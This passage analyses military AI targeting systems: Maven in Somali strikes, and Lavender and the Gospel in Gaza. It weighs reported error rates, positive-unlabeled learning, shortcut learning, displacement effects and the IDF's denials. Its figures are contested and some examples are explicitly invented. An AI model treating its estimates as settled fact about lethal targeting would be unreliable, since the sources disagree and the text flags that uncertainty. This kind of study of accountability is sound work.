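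Maven may still have contributed to the deaths, because without the detection the commander might never have known about the vehicle. Better recall gives commanders more objects to judge, and therefore more chances to make mistakes if the rule for deciding who is hostile is poor.

*Point, click, destroy* recounts how American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst saw a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice the man, and Maven later detected him on the same video in under a second. Maven's supporters cite cases like this to argue that better detection reduces civilian deaths. One clip shows that Maven can be faster, but a fair comparison would also count how often it detected people who were not there. The benefit also depends on operators treating an unexpected person as a reason to wait.

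The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After NPR investigated the attack, the Pentagon opened a second review, but it has never released the results.

### Strikes in Somalia

Airwars also compared the two years before Maven's arrival in Somalia with the two years after. It compiles its records from statements by US Africa Command (AFRICOM), local and international news, photographs, videos, social media and internal military documents (The Intercept, 2020). The death counts are minimums, and some of the strikes are alleged. Bot Mutiny reports all the figures below except deaths per strike, which are calculated.

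| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

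The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians is weaker. The reported shares are roughly nine strikes out of 64 before and 31 out of 153 after. If the risk had stayed the same, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four. Changes in reporting could also affect the difference, because journalists and monitors paid more attention to Somalia as the number of strikes grew.

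Finding more targets was one of Maven's aims, and a faster targeting process could lead to more strikes, but the rules for strikes changed first. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

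The timing of the strikes fits the change of rules better than the arrival of Maven. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, or nearly four a month. In 2018, Maven's first full year in Somalia, there were 47, which is also nearly four a month. This is hard to see in Airwars' comparison because its "before" period combines about sixteen months under the old rules with eight under the new ones. Strikes rose sharply again in early 2019, when Amnesty counted 24 in two months. Maven could have played a part by then, since the operators had disconnected it at first and only later found uses for it. No public record of individual strikes shows whether it did.

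At least one of the deaths that Amnesty attributed to the broader mandate came before Maven. The Intercept (2019) cites Amnesty's report that a strike on 12 November 2017 killed three civilian men who had gone to irrigate farmland. Poor information on the ground is another possible cause. The Nation's *Death From Above* quotes a senior Somali security official as saying there was "not enough intelligence to justify kinetic strikes". Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that a wider investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, which also used Airwars data, linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept.

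AFRICOM officials said in 2019 that strikes had increased because local partners had become more capable and were fighting more often, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). The command denied that the strikes Amnesty investigated had killed civilians, and said that al-Shabaab, the insurgent group it was fighting, had an interest in inventing such claims. By then, AFRICOM had reported 110 strikes and 800 dead fighters. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty told The Intercept (2019) that it was "just not plausible" that none of the dead were civilians.

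The joint investigation includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. A Palantir spokesperson said the company's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians.

Shabibi argues mainly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support that claim, but they do not show that Maven increased harm. Bot Mutiny quotes The Intercept's acknowledgement that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. To measure Maven's effect, an investigator would need to know, for each strike, whether Maven was running, what it marked and whether anyone acted on the mark, and then compare strikes made under the same rules.

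The American military may not have records of which strikes used AI. On one night in February 2024, American forces carried out 85 strikes on Iranian-backed groups in Iraq and Syria, and a defence official later said that Maven had helped to select targets. A missile that night killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. The military acknowledged that one of its strikes had probably killed him but could not say whether it had used AI in that strike, according to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*.

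## How the Gaza scoring system is reported to have learned, 2021 to 2024

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, developed a system called Lavender to find members of armed groups in Gaza. According to officers who used it, Lavender scored almost every resident on how likely they were to be a militant. Its purpose resembles SKYNET's, but nobody has published its test results or a full description of its design. Outsiders' knowledge of it comes from interviews with officers, a talk, a book and a human rights group's technical analysis. Of these sources, only the officers said they had worked with Lavender itself.

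### Who described what

The interviews appear in *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The journalist Yuval Abraham spoke to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and helped to generate targets with AI. The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024) draws on the same testimony and notes that the officers did not specify what kinds of data were used to train Lavender or how the program reached its conclusions. The Israeli army denies using any AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

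In February 2023, eight months before the war, a colonel identified only as Yoav, who led Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, told a conference at Tel Aviv University about a system that finds "dangerous people" from a list of people the army had already incriminated. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports his claim that the system did in seconds what had taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. Published reports of the talk do not name the system, but Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) takes it to be either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

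*The Human-Machine Team* (Y.S, 2021) proposed a "targets machine" that would draw on all of an army's data and sensors. Its author, Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, imagined having 80,000 targets ready before a war and adding 1,500 on each day of fighting, which he thought human analysts could never manage alone. The book does not mention Lavender, and the passage with these numbers is about finding Hezbollah's hidden rocket launchers, not people.

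Most descriptions of Lavender combine these sources, so it helps to keep track of where each detail comes from.

| Reported detail | Source | About Lavender by name? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents | Officers, in +972 Magazine | Yes |
| Training on known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad | Officers, in +972 Magazine | Yes |
| A score from 1 to 100 | Officers, in +972 Magazine | Yes |
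| Civil defence workers in the training data | One person who worked with the team that trained it, in +972 Magazine | Yes |
| A lower threshold on days with too few targets | A senior officer, in +972 Magazine | Yes |
| Use of suspects' close contacts and of officers' feedback | Yoav's talk, in The Jerusalem Post | No |
| Positive-unlabeled learning | Human Rights Watch, from Yoav's presentation | No |
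| Shared chat groups, frequent changes of phone or address | Sariel's book, as reported by +972 Magazine and Human Rights Watch | No |

### From surveillance to a score

According to Yoav, who gave the clearest account of the steps, the developers start with groups of known people, work out each person's close circle of contacts, calculate features, rank the results and choose thresholds. Intelligence officers then give feedback on the results, and the developers use this feedback to improve the algorithm. He said the unit's new methods helped produce 200 new targets during the ten-day operation in Gaza in May 2021, and that such work had sometimes taken almost a year.

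The officers who spoke about Lavender mainly described its mistakes, and most of what they revealed about its features comes from those descriptions. They said it flagged people whose communication patterns resembled those of known operatives, which implies that it used records of calls or messages. The more specific features that readers may associate with Lavender come from Sariel's book, which gives examples of what could raise a person's score, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address frequently. Human Rights Watch offers these examples only as a possible guide to Lavender, and nobody has published a list of the features it used.

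Sariel also wrote that people would choose the features at first, but the machine would later identify others by itself. If Lavender's developers followed this plan, even their original list of features would not show what the model came to rely on.

It is also unclear what the scores from 1 to 100 meant. The officers said the score expressed how likely a person was to be a militant, but a score of 90 could mean a 90% chance or only that 90% of residents scored lower. If the system ranked all 2.3 million residents in this second way, 230,000 people would score 90 or above.

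People set the threshold above which a score made someone a potential target. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the list reached 37,000 people at its peak. He said the number depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is".

That remark is ambiguous. Officers may have lowered the cut-off on existing scores, which would add people who look less like known operatives. Or the developers may have changed who counted as an operative in the training data, which would change the scores and could move a person from the bottom of the list to the top. The Guardian reports that Unit 8200 refined the algorithm and adjusted its search parameters in the first weeks of the war, so both may have happened.

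A separate system, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The IDF (2024) describes it as a tool that combines data from separate databases and suggests physical objects with a possible military connection for an analyst to investigate. Media reports summarised by Human Rights Watch list its targets as military sites (including tunnels), the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, an earlier +972 investigation reported that the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically". Human Rights Watch thinks it probably also uses positive-unlabeled learning, but has less information about it than about Lavender. If a home becomes a target because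 a suspected militant lives there, any mistake about the person is also a mistake about the building. Power targets raise a different problem, because the building itself does not have to be military in any way.

### Learning from a list of known members

The simplest approach to positive-unlabeled learning is to treat everyone who is not on the list of known members as a non-member and train a classifier to separate the two groups. Such a classifier learns the probability that a person with certain features is on the list. If everyone on the list really is a member, that probability is

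P(labelled | x) = e(x) × P(member | x),

where x stands for the person's features. The term e(x) is the labelling propensity, the probability that a member with those features has been identified and entered in the training data.

An even propensity does little harm because it leaves the ranking correct. If the intelligence service has identified half of all members, whatever their habits, every score is half what it should be, so a person with a 10% chance of being a member gets a score of 5%. If the propensity varies with the features, people can rank highly because the service would have been likely to find them if they were members, even when they probably are not.

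There is reason to think the propensity varied in Gaza. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were, although most of the people Lavender marked were supposedly junior. The known operatives therefore probably included too many commanders and other people whom Israel had reason to watch. A commander who phones many subordinates leaves a very different record from a fighter who rarely calls anyone. The IDF disputes that Lavender scores people, but says its tools rely on intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised. On this account too, what the army knows about a person depends partly on where its analysts looked earlier.

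When a service is more likely to identify some kinds of member than others, developers can correct for the difference if they know those probabilities. For example, if the service has identified only one in twenty members of a certain kind, they can count each identified member twenty times. But to measure the probabilities, they need a sample of members whom the service found in some other way, and no public source says whether Unit 8200 had one.

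### An example with a million people

Suppose 30,000 people in a population of one million belong to an armed group. According to The Guardian, American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 people. The other numbers in this example are invented.

A trait, such as changing phones often, occurs in 40% of members and 20% of everyone else. Because the intelligence service watches people who change phones often, it has identified half of the members with the trait but only 5% of the members without it.

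| | With the trait | Without the trait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 12,000 | 18,000 | |
| Other people | 194,000 | 776,000 | |
| Members on the list | 6,000 | 900 | |
| Share who are members | 5.8% | 2.3% | 2.6 |
| Share who are on the list | 2.9% | 0.11% | 26 |

A person with the trait is about 2.6 times as likely to be a member as a person without it, but a classifier trained on the list gives that person a score about 26 times as high. The classifier exaggerates the difference tenfold because the service is ten times as likely to have identified a member who has the trait (50%) as one who doesn't (5%). If the trait were equally common among members and other people, it would be a pure spurious correlate, unrelated to membership, but the classifier would still score people who had it ten times as high.

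An ordinary held-out test would not reveal the problem. Of the 6,900 members on the list, 87% have the trait, so a rule that flags everyone with the trait would find about 87% of any listed members the developers held back at random. But the rule finds only 40% of all members, and 94% of the people it flags are not members.

More records of the same kind would not help either. The developers can count how many people have the trait and how many of them are on the list, but different situations can produce the same counts. Suppose instead that 24,000 of the 30,000 members have the trait and the service knows a quarter of them, while it knows 15% of the other 6,000. The list again contains 6,000 people with the trait and 900 without it, but the trait now makes a person about 15 times as likely to be a member. The developers cannot tell from the data whether the correct ratio is 2.6 or 15.

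Human Rights Watch argues that applying positive-unlabeled learning to a large population relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork". This criticism is too sweeping, because the method can rank people correctly if the list is a fair sample of all members. It better describes cases like the example, in which the developers have to guess the propensity.

The feedback Yoav described could make the exaggeration worse. Suppose officers review people with high scores and correctly identify another 3,000 members, all of whom have the trait. The service now knows 75% of members with the trait but still only 5% of those without it. After retraining, the ratio of scores rises from 26 to about 39. The new labels are correct, but they all come from the part of the population the service was already searching.

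Feedback can also help, because when officers investigate a person with a high score and conclude that he is not a member, the developers gain a confirmed non-member, which the original list could not provide. Officers could also find members who had received low scores, but only if they investigated some people with low scores. It is not publicly known whether they did.

### When the whole population moves

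On 13 October 2023, six days after the Hamas-led attack on Israel, the Israeli army told everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) reported the following September that virtually all of Gaza's residents had been displaced and that over 60% of homes were destroyed or severely damaged. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that during war Palestinians change phones all the time, lose contact with their families, or give their phones to a friend or a wife.

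Frequent changes of address or phone, two of Sariel's examples, may have been unusual in Gaza before the war, but during it they could describe almost anyone. If displacement raises the share of non-members with the trait in the example from 20% to 80%, the number who have it quadruples, from 194,000 to 776,000. How well the trait then distinguishes members from non-members depends on whether members move as well. In the last column below, members without the trait acquire it at the same rate as non-members without it, so 85% of members end up with it.

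| | Before displacement | Only non-members change | Members change too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-members with the trait | 194,000 | 776,000 | 776,000 |
| Members with the trait | 12,000 | 12,000 | 25,500 |
| Members among people with the trait | 5.8% | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Members among people without it | 2.3% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Ratio | 2.6 | 0.18 | 1.4 |

If members stay where they are, perhaps because they have orders to fight there, the trait becomes evidence against membership. If they move like everyone else, it becomes nearly useless as evidence. In both cases, a classifier that nobody had retrained would still give people with the trait a score 26 times as high.

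This distribution shift would also harm a classifier that had learned the correct ratio of 2.6, but the trait would affect its scores much less. Displacement does the most harm when uneven propensity has already led the classifier to give too much weight to a habit that war makes common.

Shared chat groups could become less informative in a similar way. If the 6,900 known members in the example were spread evenly through the million people, a random chat group of ten people would have about a 7% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 200 would have about a 75% chance. Real groups are not random, but displaced people who join large groups to find shelter, food or missing relatives will share them with many strangers. Sharing such a group with a militant might therefore be weaker evidence that two people know each other than sharing a small group was before the war.

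Retraining would help with some of this. Yoav said his unit had updated its systems 150 times in the ten days of fighting in 2021. He also said its platforms "go crazy with a lot of edge cases during wartime", so his team knew that war could disrupt them. According to the officers, the army gave general approval to use Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, about a week after the evacuation order, so the developers had some time to adjust it. But retraining does not remove the uneven propensity. If only non-members had changed their habits, a classifier retrained on current records would give people with the trait a score about 1.8 times as high, which is still ten times the correct ratio of 0.18.

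Sariel warned that an army cannot know whether a target is still relevant a few weeks or months after finding it, and that many targets change as soon as a war begins. His warning was about individual targets, but the habits that a model uses to recognise new ones can also go out of date.

No public evidence shows how much displacement affected Lavender's scores, because it is not known which features it used, what period its records covered or how often the developers retrained it. The sources told +972 Magazine that displacement and the destruction of homes later made it harder for the army to rely on intelligence databases and the programs that located people's houses.

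### Who was wrongly flagged, and why

The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a device that had once belonged to an operative. Shortcut learning would not explain all of these errors.

An overly broad label is the best explanation for why Lavender reportedly selected civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the data science team told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when it trained Lavender. He said the training data included civil defence workers, as well as employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not regard as militants. Even if one believed that these workers deserved to die, he argued, including them made Lavender more likely to select civilians by mistake across the whole population.

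His argument is sound. The formula for the labelling propensity assumes that everyone on the list is a member. Suppose, in the example, that 5,000 civil defence workers share a recognisable pattern of calls, that none of them is a member, and that the developers put 1,000 of them on the list. One in five people with this pattern is on the list, compared with one in 34 people with the suspicious trait. The other 4,000 workers would receive scores about seven times as high as those of people with the trait. A classifier can produce this result without any shortcut, by accurately learning the labels its developers gave it, and the result would count as a success in a held-out test.

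Another source said the category was vague, and asked whether it included someone who helped Hamas without receiving a salary, or someone who had left the organisation. A developer has to answer such questions for every person on the list, and the classifier then applies the answers to everyone else. Human Rights Watch points out that the Israeli military has used very broad definitions in the West Bank, where it has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and detained people merely for belonging to such groups or identifying with them. Human Rights Watch does not claim to know whether Lavender's developers used the same definitions.

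A broad label may also explain why Lavender flagged police officers. B. said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the system began to include police officers and civil defence personnel, who helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers. But +972 Magazine does not say whether the training data included police officers. If it did not, Lavender may have flagged them because they called the same officials as militants, or worked in the same places. These habits would be either a shortcut or a genuine but weak cue, depending on how well they indicate membership.

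A shortcut is most plausible in the scoring of relatives. A militant's brother may phone him every day, live at the same address and belong to the same family chat groups. Yoav's method started from the close circle of known people, so it would reach relatives early. If Israeli intelligence had also found many of its known operatives by following the contacts of earlier suspects, contact with a suspect would predict being on the list of known operatives much better than it predicted being a militant. A classifier could then give relatives high scores because the service was likely to investigate people like them.

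But militants do have contact with other militants, so a classifier might flag relatives even if its list were a fair sample. Contact would then be a relevant but weak cue, as travel may have been for the Pakistani reporter in SKYNET's results. To distinguish the two explanations, a tester would need militants whom the army had identified without following contacts, for example from captured membership records. If the classifier scored them much lower than militants found through contacts, it would have learned the service's way of searching. No such test of Lavender is public. Nobody has demonstrated that it learned shortcuts, which is an inference from how its developers reportedly trained it.

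People flagged because they share a name and nickname with an operative are victims of an identity error, in which a person or program has attached one man's records to another. The score may be right for the operative and still lead the army to the wrong house. Using family names to identify people may add to the problem. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website, including the surnames of the largest extended families in each of Gaza's 620 blocks. The data seem to belong to a system for monitoring evacuation, and nothing connects them to Lavender. But they show that many people in one area can share a surname, so matching a name and a district does not reliably identify a person.

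A phone passed from an operative to someone else can cause an identity error at two stages. If the records link the phone's earlier calls to its new user, the new user receives the operative's score. If the score is attached to the right man but the army tracks his old phone to find him, it finds whoever now has the phone. B. described the second kind of error, saying that an operative would give his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and the army would bomb that person at home with his family. Even a classifier with no shortcuts and perfect labels would not prevent this. A shortcut could contribute if the model had learned to treat any phone once used by an operative as suspicious, but the officers did not mention such a feature.

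B. said that phones passed on in this way caused most of Lavender's mistakes. If he was right, the most common known error was not shortcut learning. But he could only have known about mistakes that someone noticed. The army could discover that the wrong man had been carrying a phone if the operative later made a call from another one. But a civilian who scored high because his habits resembled those of people under surveillance would look like a correct match unless somebody investigated him.

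## What was checked in Gaza, and the dispute over it

Journalists have described only one evaluation of Lavender, which they know of from officers' testimony. +972 Magazine's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected as targets, and found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. Until then, officers had used its lists only as an aid. After the check, the army let them adopt the lists wholesale. If Lavender marked a man as a militant, officers were to treat that essentially as an order and did not have to look at the raw intelligence behind it. The Israeli military denies that such a kill list existed.

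### What the 90% measures

The sample came from people Lavender had already selected, so the 90% is an estimate of precision. It does not measure how many militants the system missed, and no source mentions a check of people with low scores.

The sample is large enough that chance matters little. If it contained 300 names, the margin of error at the 95% confidence level is about 3.4 percentage points either way, which is smaller than the other uncertainties.

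The army reportedly lowered the threshold for listing a name on days with too few targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list of 20,000 names is 90% correct, and that a lower threshold adds 17,000 names of which 60% are correct. The combined list of 37,000 would be only 76% correct, even if the original check was sound. No source reports which threshold applied to the sample, or whether anyone repeated the check later.

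The meaning of "affiliation with Hamas" is also unclear. Hamas governed Gaza, so the phrase could cover a clerk or a civil defence worker as well as a fighter. Yet the same article describes the remaining 10% as people who were not members of Hamas's military wing, which is a different measure. If the checkers accepted any affiliation, the share of fighters may have been well below 90%. The IDF's stated standard for a lawful target is narrower and covers members of organised armed groups and people who directly participate in hostilities.

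The size of the list is a reason to suspect that the checkers used a broad definition. If 90% of the 37,000 names were correct, the list contained 33,300 militants. The pre-war estimates in The Guardian put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000. Fighters from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender was also meant to identify, might account for the difference, and the estimates may have been too low. But on these figures, Lavender would have identified nearly every fighter in Gaza while wrongly flagging only 0.16% of everyone else. SKYNET's first random forest missed half the couriers at a similar false-alarm rate, 0.18%.

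That would be remarkable for a system built to find junior operatives Israel had not routinely tracked. The result is easier to explain if the sample came from a shorter list, if the checkers counted affiliates as well as fighters, or if they confirmed too many names.

### Checking a file against itself

The sources did not identify the checkers beyond "intelligence personnel" or say what evidence they used. If the checkers read the same records used to produce the scores, they could have missed the errors that a shortcut causes.

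A man with no affiliation might get a high score because he shares several chat groups with known operatives who happen to be his neighbours. If a checker opens his file, sees the chat groups and concludes that he is affiliated, the checker has repeated the model's mistake from the same evidence, but the check counts as a success. Testing a radar classifier on a tank that stands on the same patch of grass as in the training images has the same weakness. A checker working from the file can still catch some errors, such as two men's records merged under one name, but not an error that everything in the file supports.

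The effect on the result can be large. Let *p* be the true precision and *c* the share of wrongly flagged people whom the checkers confirm anyway. If the checkers confirm everyone who was correctly flagged, the accuracy they report is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Setting this to 0.9 gives *p* = (0.9 − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

| Share of wrong names that checkers confirm | True precision when they report 90% | Wrong names in a list of 37,000 |
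|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3,700 |
| 25% | 87% | 4,900 |
| 50% | 80% | 7,400 |
| 75% | 60% | 14,800 |

Nobody has published a value for *c*. Checkers can also wrongly reject real militants whose files contain little, which would make the true precision higher than in the table. A bigger sample would not help, because the checkers would still confirm the same share of wrong names. Whoever ran the check could have estimated *c* by mixing in the files of people whom other evidence had already cleared, without telling the checkers which files these were.

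### What 3,700 wrong names would mean

A 10% error rate applied to 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that the rate comes from sources' accounts of an internal assessment, not from an independent audit. Even if the rate is right, 3,700 is the number of names wrongly listed, not the number of civilians killed.

The army did not attack everyone on the list. One officer, E., told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. This is hard to reconcile with other testimony. General approval of the lists came only after about two weeks, and another source said that officers put everyone marked by Lavender into the tracking programs a few weeks later, when ground troops were already in Gaza. If E. is right, the list probably never led to an attack on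 most of the people on it.

The figure also excludes people killed alongside a target. The sources said the army usually attacked these men at home, at night, and that in the first weeks it permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. An officer called A. gave the example of one operative in a house with ten civilians, usually women and children. If 1,000 such strikes killed everyone in the house and a tenth of the targets were misidentified, the dead would include 100 misidentified men and 10,000 people who were not targets. A perfect classifier would not reduce those 10,000 deaths if the number of strikes stayed the same.

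### Twenty seconds per name

After the sample check, the sources said, officers verified only that a suspected junior militant was a man before his house was bombed. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman among the targets was probably a mistake. B., the senior officer who had described the movable threshold, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said it does not take long to tell a male voice from a female one. At 20 seconds each, one person could clear all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

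Listening to a voice can catch a common error, in which an operative has passed his phone to his wife. It doesn't help when he has passed the phone to his son or brother, and B. said that mistakes of that kind were the most frequent. It also misses every civilian man whose habits resemble those of known operatives. Because the known operatives were men, the people who resemble them in the data are likely to be mostly men too. If a fifth of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to women, the check would remove 740 and leave 2,960, lowering the error rate only from 10% to about 8%. One source said that Lavender also marked some minors, and the check as described did not cover age.

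A slower review would not necessarily be better. An officer who spent an hour reading the records behind the score could still accept a score based on a shortcut, for the same reason that the people who checked the sample could.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of searching for evidence oneself. In a laboratory experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually but not always right. The students with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to announce and followed its wrong recommendations that contradicted other instruments they knew to be reliable.

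B.'s account partly fits automation bias. He said the officers checked more at first and stopped when Lavender seemed to be "getting it right" most of the time. But the officers also described instructions and constant pressure to produce targets. An officer who checks only the target's sex because the protocol requires nothing else is following the protocol rather than showing automation bias. Training him to be more sceptical would do little unless the protocol also changed.

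B. also defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a reasonable argument, since angry and exhausted people make mistakes too. Testing it would require comparing the officers' error rate with Lavender's on the same cases, and no such comparison is public.

### Testimony from 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation of Israel's use of commercial AI models, in which an Israeli intelligence officer described a mistake involving a list of school students. The list came from an exam but had been included in several people's profiles as incriminating material. Anyone who opened the document and could read Arabic would have seen what it was. Reviewing the raw intelligence would catch this kind of error, but a 20-second check of someone's voice would not. The account is one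 officer's recollection and does not show how Lavender scored the students. It is also not clearly an example of shortcut learning, because the document may have been mistranslated or mislabelled before any model learned from it.

The documentary *NAZA* (a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage), which appeared in September 2026, contains a second figure for Lavender's errors. Yuval Abraham, the journalist behind the 2024 investigation, directed it with Rachel Szor, and The Guardian produced it. According to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, one of the film's 24 anonymous interviewees says Lavender had a 15% margin of error, attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members, and "certainly" recommended thousands of people who did not belong to the group.

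Fifteen per cent of those phone numbers is 9,000 to 10,500, but one person may have several phones, so this figure can't simply replace the 3,700. If the 2024 figure came from 300 names or more, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and 15%. The two speakers may have meant different dates, thresholds or definitions of an error.

The Times of Israel criticizes the film on several points. The film gives no role or pseudonym for most of its speakers, so viewers often cannot tell how close a speaker was to the events or how many people support a claim. Some English subtitles are firmer than the spoken Hebrew, and the filmmakers did not ask the military for a response before release. One interviewee says that a strike based on Lavender's analysis killed an elderly woman and her family. If true, this would mean that even the check of the target's sex had failed or been skipped. The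 film gives no date, place or second source for this claim.

In Arab News' *'NAZA' team spoke to more than 100 sources for film*, The Guardian defends the work by saying that the team interviewed over 100 people in three years, including senior commanders who authorised strikes, and used leaked classified documents. It adds that the Associated Press, The New York Times and The Washington Post have confirmed the use of AI-driven systems and the loosening of safeguards. This is good evidence that the systems exist, but much weaker evidence for a particular error rate. No public document shows how anyone arrived at 10% or 15%.

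### The Israeli military's case

The IDF denies that Lavender selects targets. In a 2024 reply to The Guardian, it called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". IDF directives require analysts to examine each case independently and verify that the person meets the legal definition of a target. Commanders must then weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each target.

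Fabian reports in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* that the ten-page reply to *NAZA* denies that AI has ever independently selected targets. The reply also denies that any directive automatically allowed a fixed number of civilian deaths, such as 20 for a junior operative.

In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, a military source described the steps leading to a strike. Analysts compile the intelligence, and an officer who is not an analyst verifies it and decides whether to propose the person as a target. Different people plan the strike, and legal advisers review both the intelligence and the plan. A commander approves the strike, rejects it or sends it back, and may reconsider if new information arrives before the attack.

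If this is how it worked, a name in Lavender was only a lead, and a quick first check would not be a scandal as long as later stages removed the weak cases. The officers who made that check would not necessarily hear what happened afterwards. The military makes this point about the film's witnesses, saying they usually describe only the "limited, initial stages". According to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*, the military also says the later stages led to demands for more intelligence, changes of weapon and cancelled strikes.

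The Guardian answers that the participants included people who worked in operations and final authorisation. *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion article in the Jewish Chronicle, replies that the filmmakers call most of their witnesses intelligence officers. It questions whether the central claims came from people with first-hand knowledge of final decisions. The question is fair, but the film's anonymous format makes it hard to answer.

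Much of the military's reply concerns what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Some of the denials also respond to a claim the officers did not make, that software ordered strikes without a human. The officers said that a human approved the software's choices with hardly any examination, and that permission to bomb still depended on an assessment of collateral damage. That assessment estimates how many civilians are near the target, not whether the target is the right man.

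The military and the officers actually contradict each other on junior suspects. The military says analysts examined every case independently, but the officers say analysts did not do so for these men.

Extra stages of review also add less protection if everyone relies on one file. Five reviewers who each independently catch half of the wrong names would let through about 3% of them. If the same misleading contacts lead all five to the same mistakes, they would let through half, as a single reviewer would. The military has not published how many names from Lavender the later stages rejected, or why.

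### Reconciling the accounts

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argues that the military and the officers may both be describing the same tools correctly. The military describes the tools' design and how the targeting process is supposed to work, while the officers describe the first weeks of an unexpected war, when tools meant to assist analysts became a way of validating targets.

Elliott's evidence for haste is the Israeli Air Force's announcement that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time, which would have given each lawyer about 17 minutes per target if every target went to one lawyer. But these strikes came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, and Elliott thinks the army had probably already validated some of the targets as known Hamas locations. The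 pace therefore shows that the campaign was hurried, but not how officers reviewed Lavender's names.

Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment on the article. He wrote that not every target file needs a lawyer and that commanders trained in the law can judge many cases themselves. He also warned against treating unnamed sources' claims as fact, and thought it equally reasonable to read the same background as evidence of an army using technology to comply with the law. Elliott defended his reading in reply, pointing out that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October who would have needed urgent air support. Elliott's reconciliation depends on accepting the officers' account of daily practice. The published pace of the strikes makes that account more plausible but cannot confirm the 20-second figure.

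*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the military's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy. It adds that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

### Policy and error

Some critics think the argument about error rates misses the larger cause of civilian deaths. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI supplied the targets the government wanted and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The article begins with an Israeli newspaper's later account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff explained that too few had been approved,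 and Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November, more than twice as many as in the whole 2014 war.

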